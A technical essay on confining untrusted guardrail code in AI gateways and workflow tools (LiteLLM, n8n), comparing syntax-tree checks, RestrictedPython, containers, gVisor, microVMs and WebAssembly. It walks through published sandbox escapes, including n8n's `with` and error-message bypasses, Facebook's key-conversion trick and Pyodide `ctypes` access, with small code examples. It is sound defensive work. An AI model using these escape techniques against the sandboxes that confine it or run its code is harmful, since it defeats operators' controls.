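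If the code tries to open a file, the controller can refuse or supply a fake one. It returns a number that the code uses in later requests to read the file. The code can inspect every object in its own process without finding the controller's files or secrets, because they are in another process's memory. An attacker would have to get the controller to do something it should not, or find a bug in PyPy that allows more than the permitted messages. PyPy's developers considered such a bug unlikely because their tools generate the C code automatically, with extra checks on memory use.

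This greatly reduces the amount of code to review. Fijalkowski estimated a couple of pages, and in *Sandbox examples* (2011), Armin Rigo, another PyPy developer, estimated a few hundred lines. But Rigo also said that nobody had seriously reviewed that code and that he knew of no real use of the sandbox. The controller needs care too. In *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code*, Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues warn that flaws in sandboxes' standard libraries are a major threat, since these libraries do the low-level work that submitted code may not do itself.

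By 2019, PyPy's developers had largely stopped maintaining its sandbox because few people were interested and it took too much work, according to *A second life for the Sandbox* (Rigo, 2019). Anvil, a British company still using an old version, paid for a month of work to revive it. In the new version, described in *Sandbox 2* (Rigo, 2019), the messages resemble ordinary requests to an operating system, and the controller can read and write the sandboxed process's memory to answer them. PyPy's documentation still describes the old version, with a warning that it is unmaintained.

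PyPy's sandbox runs a whole program in a separate process, so a gateway could not simply substitute it for `exec`. The gateway would have to send each message to that process and wait for the guardrail's decision. Helpers such as `regex_match` could run in the sandbox with the guardrail, since they only process text. The HTTP helper would have to stay outside, in the controller, which could check each address before connecting.

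## Syntax-tree checks and restricted forms of Python

PyPy's sandbox accepts the whole Python language and confines the process that runs it. When BerriAI replaced LiteLLM's text filter in April 2026, it kept running guardrails inside the gateway's process but required them to be written in a reduced form of Python. A developer can reduce a language by rejecting programs whose syntax tree contains forbidden constructs, by rewriting programs so that a check runs before each sensitive operation, or by writing a new interpreter that supports only a few constructs.

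### What the parser finds

For `record["sal" + "ary"]`, Python's parser produces a syntax tree that looks roughly like this:

```
Subscript                  (a lookup in square brackets)
    Name: record
    BinOp: Add             (an addition)
        Constant: "sal"
        Constant: "ary"
```

Checking the syntax tree avoids some of the text filter's mistakes. The tree omits comments, so `record["name"]  # ignores salary` no longer causes a false alarm. The parser also decodes escape codes, so `"\x73alary"` appears in the tree as "salary". And the checker can distinguish a lookup of "salary" from a message to the user that contains the word.

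But the finished word isn't in the tree, because Python has not yet done the addition. The checker could do this addition itself, but it can't work out which key `record[message]` uses, so it has to either accept all such computed keys or reject them all.

Attributes written with a dot are easier to check. In `employee.salary`, the name after the dot is part of the program's text, and Python doesn't allow a computed string there, so a tree check can find every dotted attribute in a program. But some functions take an attribute's name as a string. `getattr(employee, "sal" + "ary")` does the same thing as `employee.salary`, so the checker has to ban `getattr` and everything else that works like it, and developers keep finding that there are more of these than they thought. Lists of banned symbols are still in use, and MoMHa, a 2026 proposal, relies on one.

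### Checking the key when it arrives

A rewriter leaves the program's logic alone and replaces each lookup with a function call:

```python
record["sal" + "ary"]            # as submitted
lookup(record, "sal" + "ary")    # after rewriting
```

Python works out a function's arguments before calling it, so `lookup` receives the finished word:

```python
def lookup(record, key):
    if key == "salary":
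        raise PermissionError("salary is private")
    return record[key]
```

This also handles `record[message]` sensibly. The program runs normally when the message is "name" and stops when it is "salary".

The check covers only the operations that the rewriter replaces. `list(record.values())` returns everything in the record, including the salary of 52000, without using a key, and `str(record)` turns the whole record into text. To block these, the rewriter would have to send `values` through a separate check, and the company would have to withhold or replace `str`. If the program doesn't need salaries, it is much simpler to delete them from the records before passing the records to it.

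### An interpreter that knows three constructs

The third technique uses Python's parser but never passes the program to `exec`. The developer writes a function that goes through the tree and carries out each construct itself:

```python
import ast

def evaluate(node, record):
    match node:
        case ast.Constant(value=value):
            return value
        case ast.BinOp(left=left, op=ast.Add(), right=right):
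            return evaluate(left, record) + evaluate(right, record)
        case ast.Subscript(value=ast.Name(id="record"), slice=key):
            return lookup(record, evaluate(key, record))
        case _:
            raise SyntaxError("not part of this language")
```

This language has constants, addition and lookups in one record. The interpreter joins "sal" and "ary" itself, so it has the full string before it looks anything up. It rejects `record.values()` because nobody wrote a case for attributes, and it will reject anything Python's developers add later for the same reason. Stinner suggested something similar to Ribbens in 2016, a calculator written from scratch. However, someone has to write and maintain every construct that users want, and each one needs its own limits on time and memory. STELP, another 2026 proposal, instead translates a program into a safe form before running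 it.

| Submitted code | Tree check that bans the key "salary" | Tree check that bans all computed keys | Check at run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `record["name"]  # ignores salary` | Accepts | Accepts | Returns "Ana" |
| `record["salary"]` | Rejects | Rejects | Stops the lookup |
| `record["sal" + "ary"]` | Accepts, and the program gets 52000 | Rejects | Stops the lookup |
| `record[message]` | Accepts, even if the message is "salary" | Rejects, even if the message is "name" | Stops the lookup only for "salary" |

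### A subset of JavaScript with a theorem

The tree check in the third column of the table is sound for these four programs, but a useful check has to be sound for every program it accepts. In 2009 Maffeis and Taly proved that one such check was sound for a subset of JavaScript they called Jt.

Jt omits everything that could turn a string into a name. It has no square-bracket lookup, no `eval` or `Function`, which run text as code, and no operations that test whether an object has a given property or loop through its property names. It also bans the identifier `constructor` everywhere, but keeps the rest of the language.

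As Maffeis and colleagues restate the theorem, code in Jt cannot read or write a variable or property unless one of these is true of its name:

1. It appears explicitly in the code.
2. It appears in a function that was loaded before the code ran.
3. It belongs to a fixed set that JavaScript can use without being asked, made up of the numbers that index arrays and eleven names such as `toString` and `length`.

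A checker can therefore collect the names in the program's text and compare them with a list. If `salary` is not among them, and no function already on the page uses it, the program will never look up `salary`, whatever messages it receives. The program can still compute strings, but it can use them only as data. This does not conflict with the halting problem, because Jt rejects many harmless programs.

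A gateway's developers would need to watch the second condition. A helper function that reads salaries on request makes them accessible again, and the theorem does not protect against this.

The proof rests on a formal description of how each construct in the third edition of the JavaScript standard behaves. It does not cover nonstandard properties that browsers had added, such as `caller`, so a site using the subset had to find those and add them to the list by hand.

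Maffeis and colleagues considered the loss of `eval` and square brackets the only serious restrictions, and thought programmers could do without `eval`. Losing square brackets would be worse in Python than in JavaScript, because Python dictionary keys cannot be read with dot notation. The first line of LiteLLM's social security example accesses `inputs["texts"]`, so under the same rule the guardrail could not read the message it was meant to check. A Python version would have to permit at least constant keys.

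### Facebook converted the name twice

Facebook used the rewriting technique to check finished strings at run time. Its preprocessor wrapped the contents of each pair of square brackets in a call to a function that compared the result with a deny-list.

There was still a way round it. JavaScript converts whatever stands in the brackets to a string, and an object can define how that conversion works. This one gives a different answer each time:

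```javascript
let answers = ["name", "salary"];
let key = { toString() { return answers.shift(); } };

String(key)      // "name"
record[key]      // looks up "salary"
```

Facebook's function converted the key once to compare it with the list, then returned the original object, which JavaScript converted again for the lookup. The developers had tried to prevent this by refusing objects as keys, but their test for objects missed a few unusual ones. Maffeis and colleagues found that application code could get hold of one in Safari and use it to escape Facebook's sandbox. Facebook then changed a different function to block that route in Safari. The researchers were not very impressed with the fix, because other browsers might have similar objects that code could reach some other way.

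Their own version converts the key to a string once and uses that string for both the check and the lookup. They proved that a rewritten program then behaves exactly like the original unless it tries to access a forbidden property, in which case it gets a property named "bad" instead. This was fiddly because converting a value can have side effects, which the rewritten program has to produce in the same order as the original. Where that precision didn't matter, they offered a much shorter check that was equally secure.

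The Python function `lookup` above has the same bug Facebook had. If submitted code can define its own kind of string, it can create a key that compares as different from "salary" in `lookup`'s check but equal to it in the dictionary lookup. The function should start by rejecting any key whose type is not exactly `str`.

Maffeis and colleagues still judged Facebook's system remarkably sound apart from some minor problems. Unlike pysandbox, by Stinner's account, the check could be repaired without taking anything away from developers.

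### A deprecated statement gets past n8n

n8n is a platform for automating workflows, many of which call AI models. Users can put short JavaScript expressions into the fields of a workflow, and n8n runs them on the server. Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, describes how researchers at the security company JFrog got out of the sandbox for these expressions (CVE-2026-1470) and out of a separate one for Python (CVE-2026-0863).

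n8n had strengthened the JavaScript sandbox after earlier reports, and by this time it had several layers. It emptied or removed dangerous global objects, searched the text for `.constructor`, and then parsed the expression and applied three more checks to the syntax tree. One of those blocked access to properties with dangerous names, including `constructor`. In JavaScript this property leads from an object to the function that created it, and from there code can reach a function that compiles text into a program.

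The checks did not allow for `with`, an old statement that lets a program leave out the name of an object:

```javascript
with (record) {
    salary            // means record.salary
}
```

Here `salary` appears in the syntax tree as an ordinary variable, with no dot or bracket for a property-access check to examine. n8n rejected `constructor` as a variable unless the program had declared it, so Nehorai declared a harmless variable with that name. The checker treated later uses as references to that variable, but JavaScript resolved them to the property inside the `with` block.

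JavaScript's documentation discourages `with`, and Nehorai suspects that this is why n8n's developers forgot it, but their parser still accepted it. Maffeis and colleagues had dealt with the problem in 2009. Their subset Jt bans `constructor` as a variable as well as a property, and a stricter subset for pages with several applications removes `with` because `with` blurs the line between variables and properties. Either rule would have stopped this escape. An allow-list of constructs would have stopped it too, because hardly anyone would have asked n8n to add `with`.

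JFrog rated the flaw 9.9 out of 10. n8n evaluates expressions in its main process, so anyone who could create a workflow could take over the whole installation. The fixed versions are 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.1.

### What Python 3.10 added to errors

n8n's Code node, a workflow step in which users write their own Python, looked stricter still. By default it allowed no imports of any kind. It removed 22 builtins, among them `open`, `getattr`, `type` and the hidden function that Python needs to define a class, and even `credits`, which prints an acknowledgement. It also checked the syntax tree for suspicious imports, calls and attributes. Nehorai's first impression was that this left little room for doing anything interesting.

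Text formatting was still available. Python can fill in a template by looking up parts of an object, and the template is a string:

```python
"{0[salary]}".format(record)      # "52000"
```

The tree contains a call to `format` and a constant, but no lookup. A rewriter that replaces square brackets would miss the lookup too, because the brackets are inside the string. The program could also build the template from pieces. Templates can also follow dotted attributes, and Nehorai used one to print the sandbox's settings, including the full list of banned builtins.

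Printing settings is a leak, but it isn't an escape, because code can't call text as a function. Ribbens gave Stinner a similar answer in 2016, and it was reasonable at the time. But Python 3.10, released in 2021, changed the error raised when a program asks for an attribute that doesn't exist. To help Python suggest the right spelling, the error now includes the missing name and the object Python searched. Sandboxed code can therefore get an object from a failed lookup, where a successful one would have produced only text. Nehorai combined the two features to recover functions that n8n had removed, and ran a system command.

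Nehorai presents this as a general weakness of syntax-tree sandboxes, which depend on assumptions that a new version of the language can break. That is right, but an upgrade did not cause n8n's flaw, since Python 3.10 was already several years old when n8n introduced this way of running Python. RestrictedPython, the library that LiteLLM now uses, had also publicly fixed a leak through the same error attribute in September 2024 (CVE-2024-47532). n8n's developers seem more likely to have worked from the usual list of dangerous functions, which was compiled before errors carried objects.

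A sandbox's maintainers therefore have to read the release notes for each new Python version and work out how hostile code could use each change. Few of those notes will mention security, because a change such as an improvement to error messages doesn't look like a security matter to the people who make it.

JFrog rated CVE-2026-0863 at 8.5, and n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2. CVE-2026-25115 and CVE-2026-27494 are two later escapes from n8n's Python sandbox.

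### How RestrictedPython prepares a program

RestrictedPython comes from Zope, a web application server whose users could write scripts through the browser. It combines a tree check with rewriting, and works in this order:

1. The host program, here the gateway, passes the submitted text to a function called `compile_restricted`. It has to be source text. As Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython* points out, the hardening takes place on the syntax tree, so ready-made bytecode is no use.
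2. Python's parser builds the tree.
3. RestrictedPython rejects the program if the tree contains a construct it doesn't support, or a name or attribute that begins with an underscore.
4. It replaces sensitive operations with calls to functions that have agreed names.
5. Python compiles the altered tree into bytecode. None of the submitted code has run yet.
6. The host runs the bytecode with `exec`, supplying a dictionary that contains the agreed functions.

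The fourth step changes a program like this:

| Submitted code | After rewriting |
| --- | --- |
| `employee.salary` | `_getattr_(employee, "salary")` |
| `record["sal" + "ary"]` | `_getitem_(record, "sal" + "ary")` |
| `for text in texts:` | `for text in _getiter_(texts):` |
| `record["name"] = "Ben"` | `_write_(record)["name"] = "Ben"` |

The agreed names begin with underscores, so the third step also prevents submitted code from replacing these functions with its own. That step also blocks the link from a helper function to its module, which X41 used against LiteLLM. Some of Python's internals, such as the records of paused functions, have names that don't begin with an underscore, so RestrictedPython still keeps a small deny-list for them.

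The host determines whether the second row of the table protects the salary. RestrictedPython makes sure the finished key reaches `_getitem_`, but the host decides what `_getitem_` does. The library's ready-made version just returns the item, so a company that wanted to keep salaries private would have to supply its own function, similar to `lookup`.

RestrictedPython's *Basic usage* lists other things the host must provide: one function for loops, another for loops that unpack several values, two special names for programs that define classes, and an implementation of `getattr` for programs that call it. If the host forgets the loop function, the first loop fails with an error, which is annoying but safe.

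RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* explains that the host has to pass a reduced set of builtins to `exec` under the `__builtins__` key. A host that omits this step repeats the mistake in LiteLLM's first live guardrails. The tree check would not block a call to `open`, because the name doesn't begin with an underscore.

By default, RestrictedPython rejects `counts[word] += 1`, the usual way to count words in Python, so the author has to write `counts[word] = counts[word] + 1`. Its restrictions are still much milder than Jt's, which is possible because most of the checking happens at run time.

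### What its maintainers promise

The front page of RestrictedPython's documentation describes the library as a tool for defining a trusted environment in which a host can run untrusted code, and states that it is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". Another page, *policy.rst*, says that RestrictedPython "only provides the raw material for restricted execution". The detailed description of the ready-made guard functions, which a host's developer would particularly want, is still marked as yet to be written.

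SecureLayer7's *LiteLLM RCE Chain*, an analysis by a security company, is much more favourable to RestrictedPython. It calls the switch to RestrictedPython the right answer, and says a well-audited library is the only durable solution because home-made Python sandboxes have failed every time. The history of those sandboxes supports the second claim. RestrictedPython has been attacked and repaired for years, and a developer starting again would probably repeat many of the old mistakes. But the host still has to make the decisions that the library leaves to it, and RestrictedPython's maintainers recommend further protective measures for the application and the server.

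The host's helper functions deserve the most attention, because RestrictedPython rewrites only the submitted code and leaves the helpers as unrestricted Python. It can stop a guardrail from looking inside `regex_replace`, but if a helper opens any file whose name it receives, the guardrail can use that helper to read any file. Stinner's attack on Ribbens's imported modules relied on the same principle.

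### An interpreter bug under the checks

Tree checks and rewriters both rely on Python to run the approved program correctly. In January 2025 this failed for RestrictedPython. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025), code could bypass RestrictedPython through a CPython bug triggered by using `try` with `except*`.

Python 3.11 introduced `except*` for handling a group of errors together. RestrictedPython allowed the construct, which was correct as far as Python's rules went. But the C code that ran it had a type confusion bug, in which the interpreter treats one kind of object as another and so misreads what is in memory. An audit of RestrictedPython alone would not have found the bug.

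RestrictedPython 6.0 added support for `except*`, so every version from 6.0 to the last one before 8.0 was vulnerable. The maintainers thought the bug should be fixed in Python itself, as it already had been for some Python versions. In the meantime, RestrictedPython 8.0 removed `except*`, which, according to the changelog, was probably useless in restricted code anyway.

There is little reason for a restricted language to allow constructs its programs don't need, because each one exposes another part of the interpreter to hostile code, and that part may have bugs. A language for checking messages could do without classes, most kinds of error handling and much else. RestrictedPython allows more than a guardrail needs because it has to serve content-management systems as well as gateways, but the host application can forbid more than the library does.

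### What LiteLLM allows now

LiteLLM's documented rules look much the same as when the text filter enforced them, but LiteLLM now enforces them differently. When SecureLayer7 submitted a one-line attack like Obsidian Security's to version 1.83.14, the gateway returned a compile error from RestrictedPython without running any of the code. (SecureLayer7 mistakenly says the new sandbox first appeared in that version.) The documentation now accurately describes guardrails as written in "Python-like code".

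The time budget also works by rewriting, or something very similar. LiteLLM checks the clock in ordinary loops and in comprehensions, which are compact loops that build a list. The 30-second limit includes time the guardrail spends waiting for other services, and it also covers statements outside the function. If a guardrail runs out of time, the gateway fails the request rather than letting the message through unchecked. This is safer, but a slow guardrail that applies to all requests could make the gateway unusable.

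A program can run for a long time without executing a loop in its own code. A badly written regular expression may take minutes to match against certain texts, and calculating an enormous power is a single operation that can also be slow. Based on LiteLLM's description of its checks, the guardrail would not reach the next check until such an operation had finished. Pysandbox's time limit had the same weakness. Other requests can usually continue in the meantime because ordinary guardrails run in their own thread. LiteLLM's documentation mentions no limit on memory.

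LiteLLM's HTTP helpers guard against a permitted address redirecting the gateway to a private one. The helper for reading pages checks every redirect before following it, and the helpers for sending data don't follow redirects. Setting `user_url_validation: false` turns these address checks off for the whole gateway.

Even with the checks on, a guardrail may send data to any public address so that it can consult an outside moderation service. It also receives the full text of the messages it checks, so a hostile guardrail can copy every prompt to its author's server without breaking the sandbox's rules. RestrictedPython can't prevent this, because the code is calling a function that the host supplied for sending data. To prevent it, LiteLLM would have to let administrators list the public addresses that each guardrail may contact, as it already does for private ones.

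Nobody appears to have published an escape from the new sandbox in its first seven months. That is mildly encouraging, since attackers were paying close attention to LiteLLM during this time, but pysandbox also seemed secure until people seriously tried to break it. An escape would have much the same consequences as before, because the guardrail still runs in the process that holds the gateway's secrets.

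## Running guardrail code in an isolated process

A gateway can run each guardrail in a second process that never receives the master key, following Stinner's advice to confine the whole process. RestrictedPython can still check the code there, but it is no longer the only protection for the gateway's secrets.

### What a child process inherits

As in PyPy's sandbox, hostile code in a second process can't reach objects in the first one's memory. But memory is only part of what code can use. A child process, meaning one that another program has started, normally runs under the same user account as its parent. It can open the same files, use the same network and read a copy of the parent's environment variables:

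```python
import os, subprocess, sys

os.environ["TOY_SECRET"] = "blue"
code = "import os; print(os.environ.get('TOY_SECRET'))"

subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-c", code])            # prints blue
subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-c", code], env={})    # prints None
```

Both calls start a new Python interpreter that looks for the secret. The first finds it, and the second doesn't because the parent passed an empty environment.

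Giving the child process an empty environment does little if it still runs under the gateway's account. Linux exposes each process's initial environment in a file under `/proc`, which other processes of the same user can normally read. The child could also read and use any passwords in the gateway's configuration file.

A Python virtual environment, such as the one Cloudera uses for custom guardrails, doesn't change this. It is essentially a folder that holds packages and a link to a Python interpreter. When that interpreter starts, it looks for imports in the folder, and the operating system treats it like any other program the user runs:

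```python
subprocess.run(["guardrail-env/bin/python", "-c", code])   # prints blue
```

When Cloudera says that guardrails cannot interfere with the workflow's environment, it may therefore mean only the installed packages.

### One escape, two outcomes in n8n

n8n's Code node shows how much the arrangement of processes matters. n8n sends a user's code to a task runner, a separate process that connects to the main n8n process, collects the task and returns the result. n8n's *Set up task runners* describes two ways to run it. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process with the same user and group as itself, which the documentation calls "insecure by design". In external mode, the runner lives in a second container (a packaged program with its own view of files, processes and network) next to the main one. Such a container is known as a sidecar.

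The Python escape that Nehorai found, CVE-2026-0863, got past n8n's syntax-tree checks in both modes. In internal mode, it gave the attacker control of the whole n8n installation. In external mode, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail*, the attacker's code ran only inside the sidecar, and Nehorai notes that reaching the underlying server would take another exploit. The advisory for a later Python escape, CVE-2026-25115, makes the same distinction between modes. Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape*, which reproduces the later escape, recommends a lower severity rating for installations in external mode.

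| n8n configuration | Where Code node scripts run | What an escape reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 with task runners off | Main n8n process | Everything n8n can access |
| Internal mode | Child process, same account | Everything n8n can access |
| External mode | Separate container | The sidecar and the data sent to it |

Many installations probably still use internal mode, because n8n's *Task runners* lists it as the default. n8n has deprecated internal mode from version 3.0, and logs a warning at startup even if the operator never chose a mode. NVD's record gives n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode, which could mislead operators, because running n8n in Docker does not enable external mode without a second image and several settings.

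The sidecar protects n8n only from code that n8n sends there. When Nehorai escaped the sandbox for JavaScript expressions in workflow fields, those expressions ran in the main process, so external mode would not have contained that attack. The sidecar also holds the shared secret it needs to connect to n8n, and code that took over the container might use this secret to pose as a runner and receive other users' tasks. By default, a runner shuts down only after it has been idle for 15 seconds, so on a busy installation the same runner can serve many tasks.

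n8n also asks operators to pay for the protection. With several n8n workers, each one needs its own sidecar. The documentation considers it reasonable to save this cost only on isolated installations that hold nothing except trusted or made-up data.

### Taking powers away from the worker

A separate container still gives code more access than it needs to check a message. The simplest to remove is root access, which operators can do with Docker's `--user` option, as X41 D-Sec advised for LiteLLM. Root can read and change almost any file in the container. Code that escapes may also have root access to the host, because root in a container is usually the same account as root on the host, unless the operator has mapped it to a different one. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges.

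n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends running the sidecar as `nobody`, an account that owns nothing. It also recommends an image without a shell or package manager, which leaves an intruder with fewer tools, and a read-only file system with a small writable folder for temporary files. Read-only files are still readable, so a guardrail worker's container should not include the gateway's configuration at all. Finally, n8n suggests a rule for AppArmor, a Linux access-control system, that stops code from reading environment variables through `/proc`.

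The next limit applies to system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program needs them to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. Linux can filter a process's system calls with a feature called seccomp, regardless of how the program's source is worded. If the filter forbids starting new programs, the kernel will block any attempt to do so, whatever forbidden words the guardrail assembles and whatever Python functions it reaches.

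A filter has more trouble with the details of a call, such as the address for a connection. These may be in the process's own memory, where another thread can change them after the filter checks them and before the kernel reads them. Facebook's check on property names had a similar flaw. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that avoids this problem for network addresses by copying the address once, checking the copy, and using that copy to connect on the program's behalf.

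Without resource limits, a guardrail in its own process can still fill the machine's memory or start processes until nothing else can run. Sandlock counts requests for memory and new processes itself so that it can work without administrator rights. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy code, but they recommend cgroups, the kernel's own accounting for groups of processes, against an attacker trying to exhaust memory.

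The worker should also have no network connection. Most guardrails only need to inspect text, and without a network, hostile code has no direct way to send that text to an attacker.

A gateway can't necessarily set all this up by itself. Switching a child process to another account usually requires root, and permission to start Docker containers is roughly equivalent to root, so granting either would make a takeover of the gateway worse. n8n's external mode avoids this problem by using a separate launcher to start the runners. Sandlock instead uses Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process give up access to files and network ports. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and refuses to run on older versions. A gateway should also refuse to run if its isolation is unavailable, because falling back to running guardrails in its own process would silently remove the protection.

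### What an attacker would still have to break

All these limits depend on the kernel, which the confined process still calls directly. gVisor's developers point out that one serious bug in a permitted system call could compromise the host. The main designs differ in what they put between the hostile code and the kernel.

Containers provide the weakest isolation between guardrail code and the host because they share the host's kernel. To escape, an attacker needs a kernel bug that the container's system call filter leaves reachable, or a bug in the software that sets up the container.

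gVisor, which Google developed, adds a program called the Sentry that acts as a kernel for the confined code. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own to the host. According to gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020), the design assumes that attackers will take over the Sentry, and a second layer of protection, meant to need a different kind of attack, confines it.

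A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel. The attacker usually has to take control of that kernel and then find a bug in the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon uses one such monitor, Firecracker, for its Lambda and Fargate services, and that E2B and Vercel use it to run code for AI agents.

WebAssembly is a program format that a runtime such as Wasmtime executes in a confined area of memory. The code can affect anything outside that area only through functions that the host program supplies. To escape, an attacker has to find either a bug in the runtime or a supplied function that allows more than it should, and is then still subject to any limits on the surrounding process.

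*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-generated code and counted the vulnerabilities published between May 2024 and May 2026 in the software beneath them. runc, which starts most Docker containers, had four, all of which allowed some form of escape. gVisor had three, none of which allowed an escape. Firecracker had two that could affect the host, although nobody had demonstrated a full takeover with either. The Linux kernel had about 3,500. Hostile guardrail code couldn't use most of those, but the total helps explain why it is worth some extra effort to keep such code away from the host's kernel.

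The designs can't be ranked by these counts, because software that more people examine tends to have more published flaws. libkrun, another microVM engine in the study, had none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not treat that as a sign of safety. They found no academic study of libkrun, and its developers run no automated search for bugs.

How a product uses isolation may matter as much as the type it chooses. Daytona ran its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off several standard protections, and operators could not restore those protections without changing Daytona's source code. Arrakis used microVMs but gave ordinary code inside them access to the kernel's virtualisation interface, which a program that checks text does not need. E2B's self-hosted version used a Firecracker release that E2B had not updated for 399 days.

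### Start-up times

Strong isolation is fast enough for most guardrails, especially if the gateway prepares workers in advance. Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times for several designs but report benchmarks only for Sandlock and Docker. In *WebAssembly and Unikernels*, Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025) measured Firecracker and Wasmtime a thousand times in each configuration.

| Isolation | What hostile code must get past | Start-up time |
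| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | Host kernel, through the permitted calls | 6 ms |
| Docker container | Host kernel or container software | 300 ms |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then its restrictions | 200 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | Usually the guest kernel, then the monitor | 94 to 100 ms, or 30 ms if already configured |
| WebAssembly (Wasmtime) | The runtime or a host function, then the process's limits | 6 to 188 ms |

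WebAssembly's times vary widely because they include compiling the program at start-up. A function that returned its input took 5.6 ms, and one that included an image-processing library took 188 ms. Keeping the compiled version avoids most of that delay. The table excludes Python's start-up time because Wang and Zheng timed a command that prints text, and Fiasco and colleagues wrote their functions in Rust.

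Language models often take seconds to answer, so a user may not notice an extra 100 ms, but starting a container for every message still adds load to the server. If a gateway receives 50 messages a second and each needs a container that takes 0.3 seconds to start, about 15 containers are starting at any moment. Loading Python once and then forking it takes less work. When a process forks, the operating system makes a copy that shares the original's memory until one of them changes it. Sandlock took about 0.53 ms to make each copy and apply its restrictions.

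Passing data adds even less delay. In Sandlock's slowest network mode, where a supervisor handles every message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. For most gateways, running and maintaining the workers will probably be a bigger burden than the delay.

### Python in WebAssembly inside n8n

Before n8n had a native Python runner, it ran Python in its main process with Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Pyodide includes a large set of functions that imitate the operating system Python needs, and some of them run JavaScript in the host program. WebAssembly confines a program's memory, which made the arrangement look safer than `exec`, but it doesn't confine that JavaScript.

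n8n blocked Python's usual function for running commands and two ways of reaching JavaScript. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, found that it had left `ctypes`, a standard module for calling functions written in C. Through that module, Python code could run commands with n8n's own rights. An internal Pyodide function offered a second way round the blocks. The flaw, CVE-2025-68668, received a severity score of 9.9 out of 10.

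An attacker needed only an account that could edit workflows. Tokarev and Itach showed that the attacker could then change n8n's database directly and become an administrator, with access to every stored credential in the company. They reported the flaw on 27 October 2025, and n8n published the fix on 24 December. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) lists versions from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0 as affected.

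The fix was to use the native Python task runner, which had been optional since version 1.111.0, according to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*. It became the default in version 2.0.0. But in its default internal mode, the runner was a child process under n8n's account. When Nehorai escaped the runner's checks a few weeks later, the escape again allowed a takeover of n8n on a default installation. The separate process gave little protection unless the operator also ran it in a separate container.

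In *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, Tokarev and Pearl (2026) found the same kind of weakness in seven other products that use Pyodide, including the spreadsheet Grist and smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building AI agents. All seven blocked selected Python features but left `ctypes` available.

What escaped code could do depended on the program running Pyodide. Node.js normally lets JavaScript open files and start programs. Deno, an alternative, requires the operator to grant each of these permissions at startup. Grist moved Pyodide to Deno, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24002* recommends Grist's gVisor sandbox for anyone who cannot upgrade. smolagents already used Deno but had allowed it to start programs so that agents could use tools, which meant escaped code could start programs too. Hugging Face removed that way of running code in May 2026.

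WebAssembly can still suit guardrails if the host gives the code access to almost nothing. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison tried running MicroPython, a much smaller version of Python, inside Wasmtime. A gateway could give such an interpreter only two functions, one to read the message and one to return a verdict. The interpreter would also need external resource limits, because *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) found that WebAssembly runtimes control the use of shared resources poorly, in some respects worse than Docker.

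### A worker that returns one verdict

Suppose a gateway wants to run the social security guardrail in a worker. It starts the worker with all the limits in place before any submitted code arrives. It then sends the guardrail's source and the message as JSON:

```json
{"input_type": "request", "texts": ["My SSN is 123-45-6789"]}
```

The message leaves out the caller's key, the rest of the conversation and anything else this guardrail doesn't use. The worker loads the code, calls `apply_guardrail` and writes `{"action": "block"}`. The code has to be loaded in the worker too, because statements outside the function run when it loads, as Obsidian Security's one-line attack did. The test page should use the same workers as live traffic, or the operator will have two sandboxes to maintain.

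The gateway must treat the reply as hostile, since the guardrail may have taken over the worker. Python's own storage format, pickle, would be a terrible choice here because loading a pickle can run code. JSON contains only data, but the gateway still has to check that it contains the right data:

```python
import json

def read_verdict(raw, number_of_texts):
    if len(raw) > 100_000:
        raise ValueError("reply too long")
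    reply = json.loads(raw)
    match reply:
        case {"action": "allow" | "block" as action} if len(reply) == 1:
            return action, None
        case {"action": "modify", "texts": list(texts)} if (
            len(reply) == 2
            and len(texts) == number_of_texts
            and all(type(text) is str for text in texts)
        ):
            return "modify", texts
    raise ValueError("not a valid verdict")
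```

The function accepts three verdicts and rejects everything else, including replies with extra fields. The gateway should stop reading once a reply reaches the length limit, because an endless reply could otherwise fill its memory before the function runs. It should also treat any error during this check as a failed guardrail.

Validation can't stop a hostile guardrail from returning false verdicts. The guardrail can block everything or allow messages it should stop, and if it has permission to use `modify`, it can rewrite the instructions in a prompt. The gateway can reduce the last risk by accepting `modify` only from guardrails that need it. For redaction, the gateway could accept only the positions of the characters to hide and replace them itself.

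Time limits work better with a separate process. The operating system can end the process even in the middle of a slow regular expression, where LiteLLM's own clock checks don't help. The gateway also has to end the worker's child processes, or a background command like the one Zenity Labs recorded would keep running. Stopping the whole container or cgroup ends them all.

After the verdict, the gateway discards the worker and its temporary files. A worker that kept running could collect messages from many users, or one user's message could affect the verdict on another's. Forking makes it practical to start a new worker for each message, as long as the process being copied has never run submitted code. Some guardrails need to keep information between messages, for instance to count how often a user has broken a rule. The gateway can keep that count itself and send it with the message.

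### When the check fails

When a worker crashes, times out or returns invalid output, the gateway has no verdict. It can either block the message (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). LiteLLM fails closed when a guardrail times out, but its moderation-service example fails open, with a comment that the author should decide which is better.

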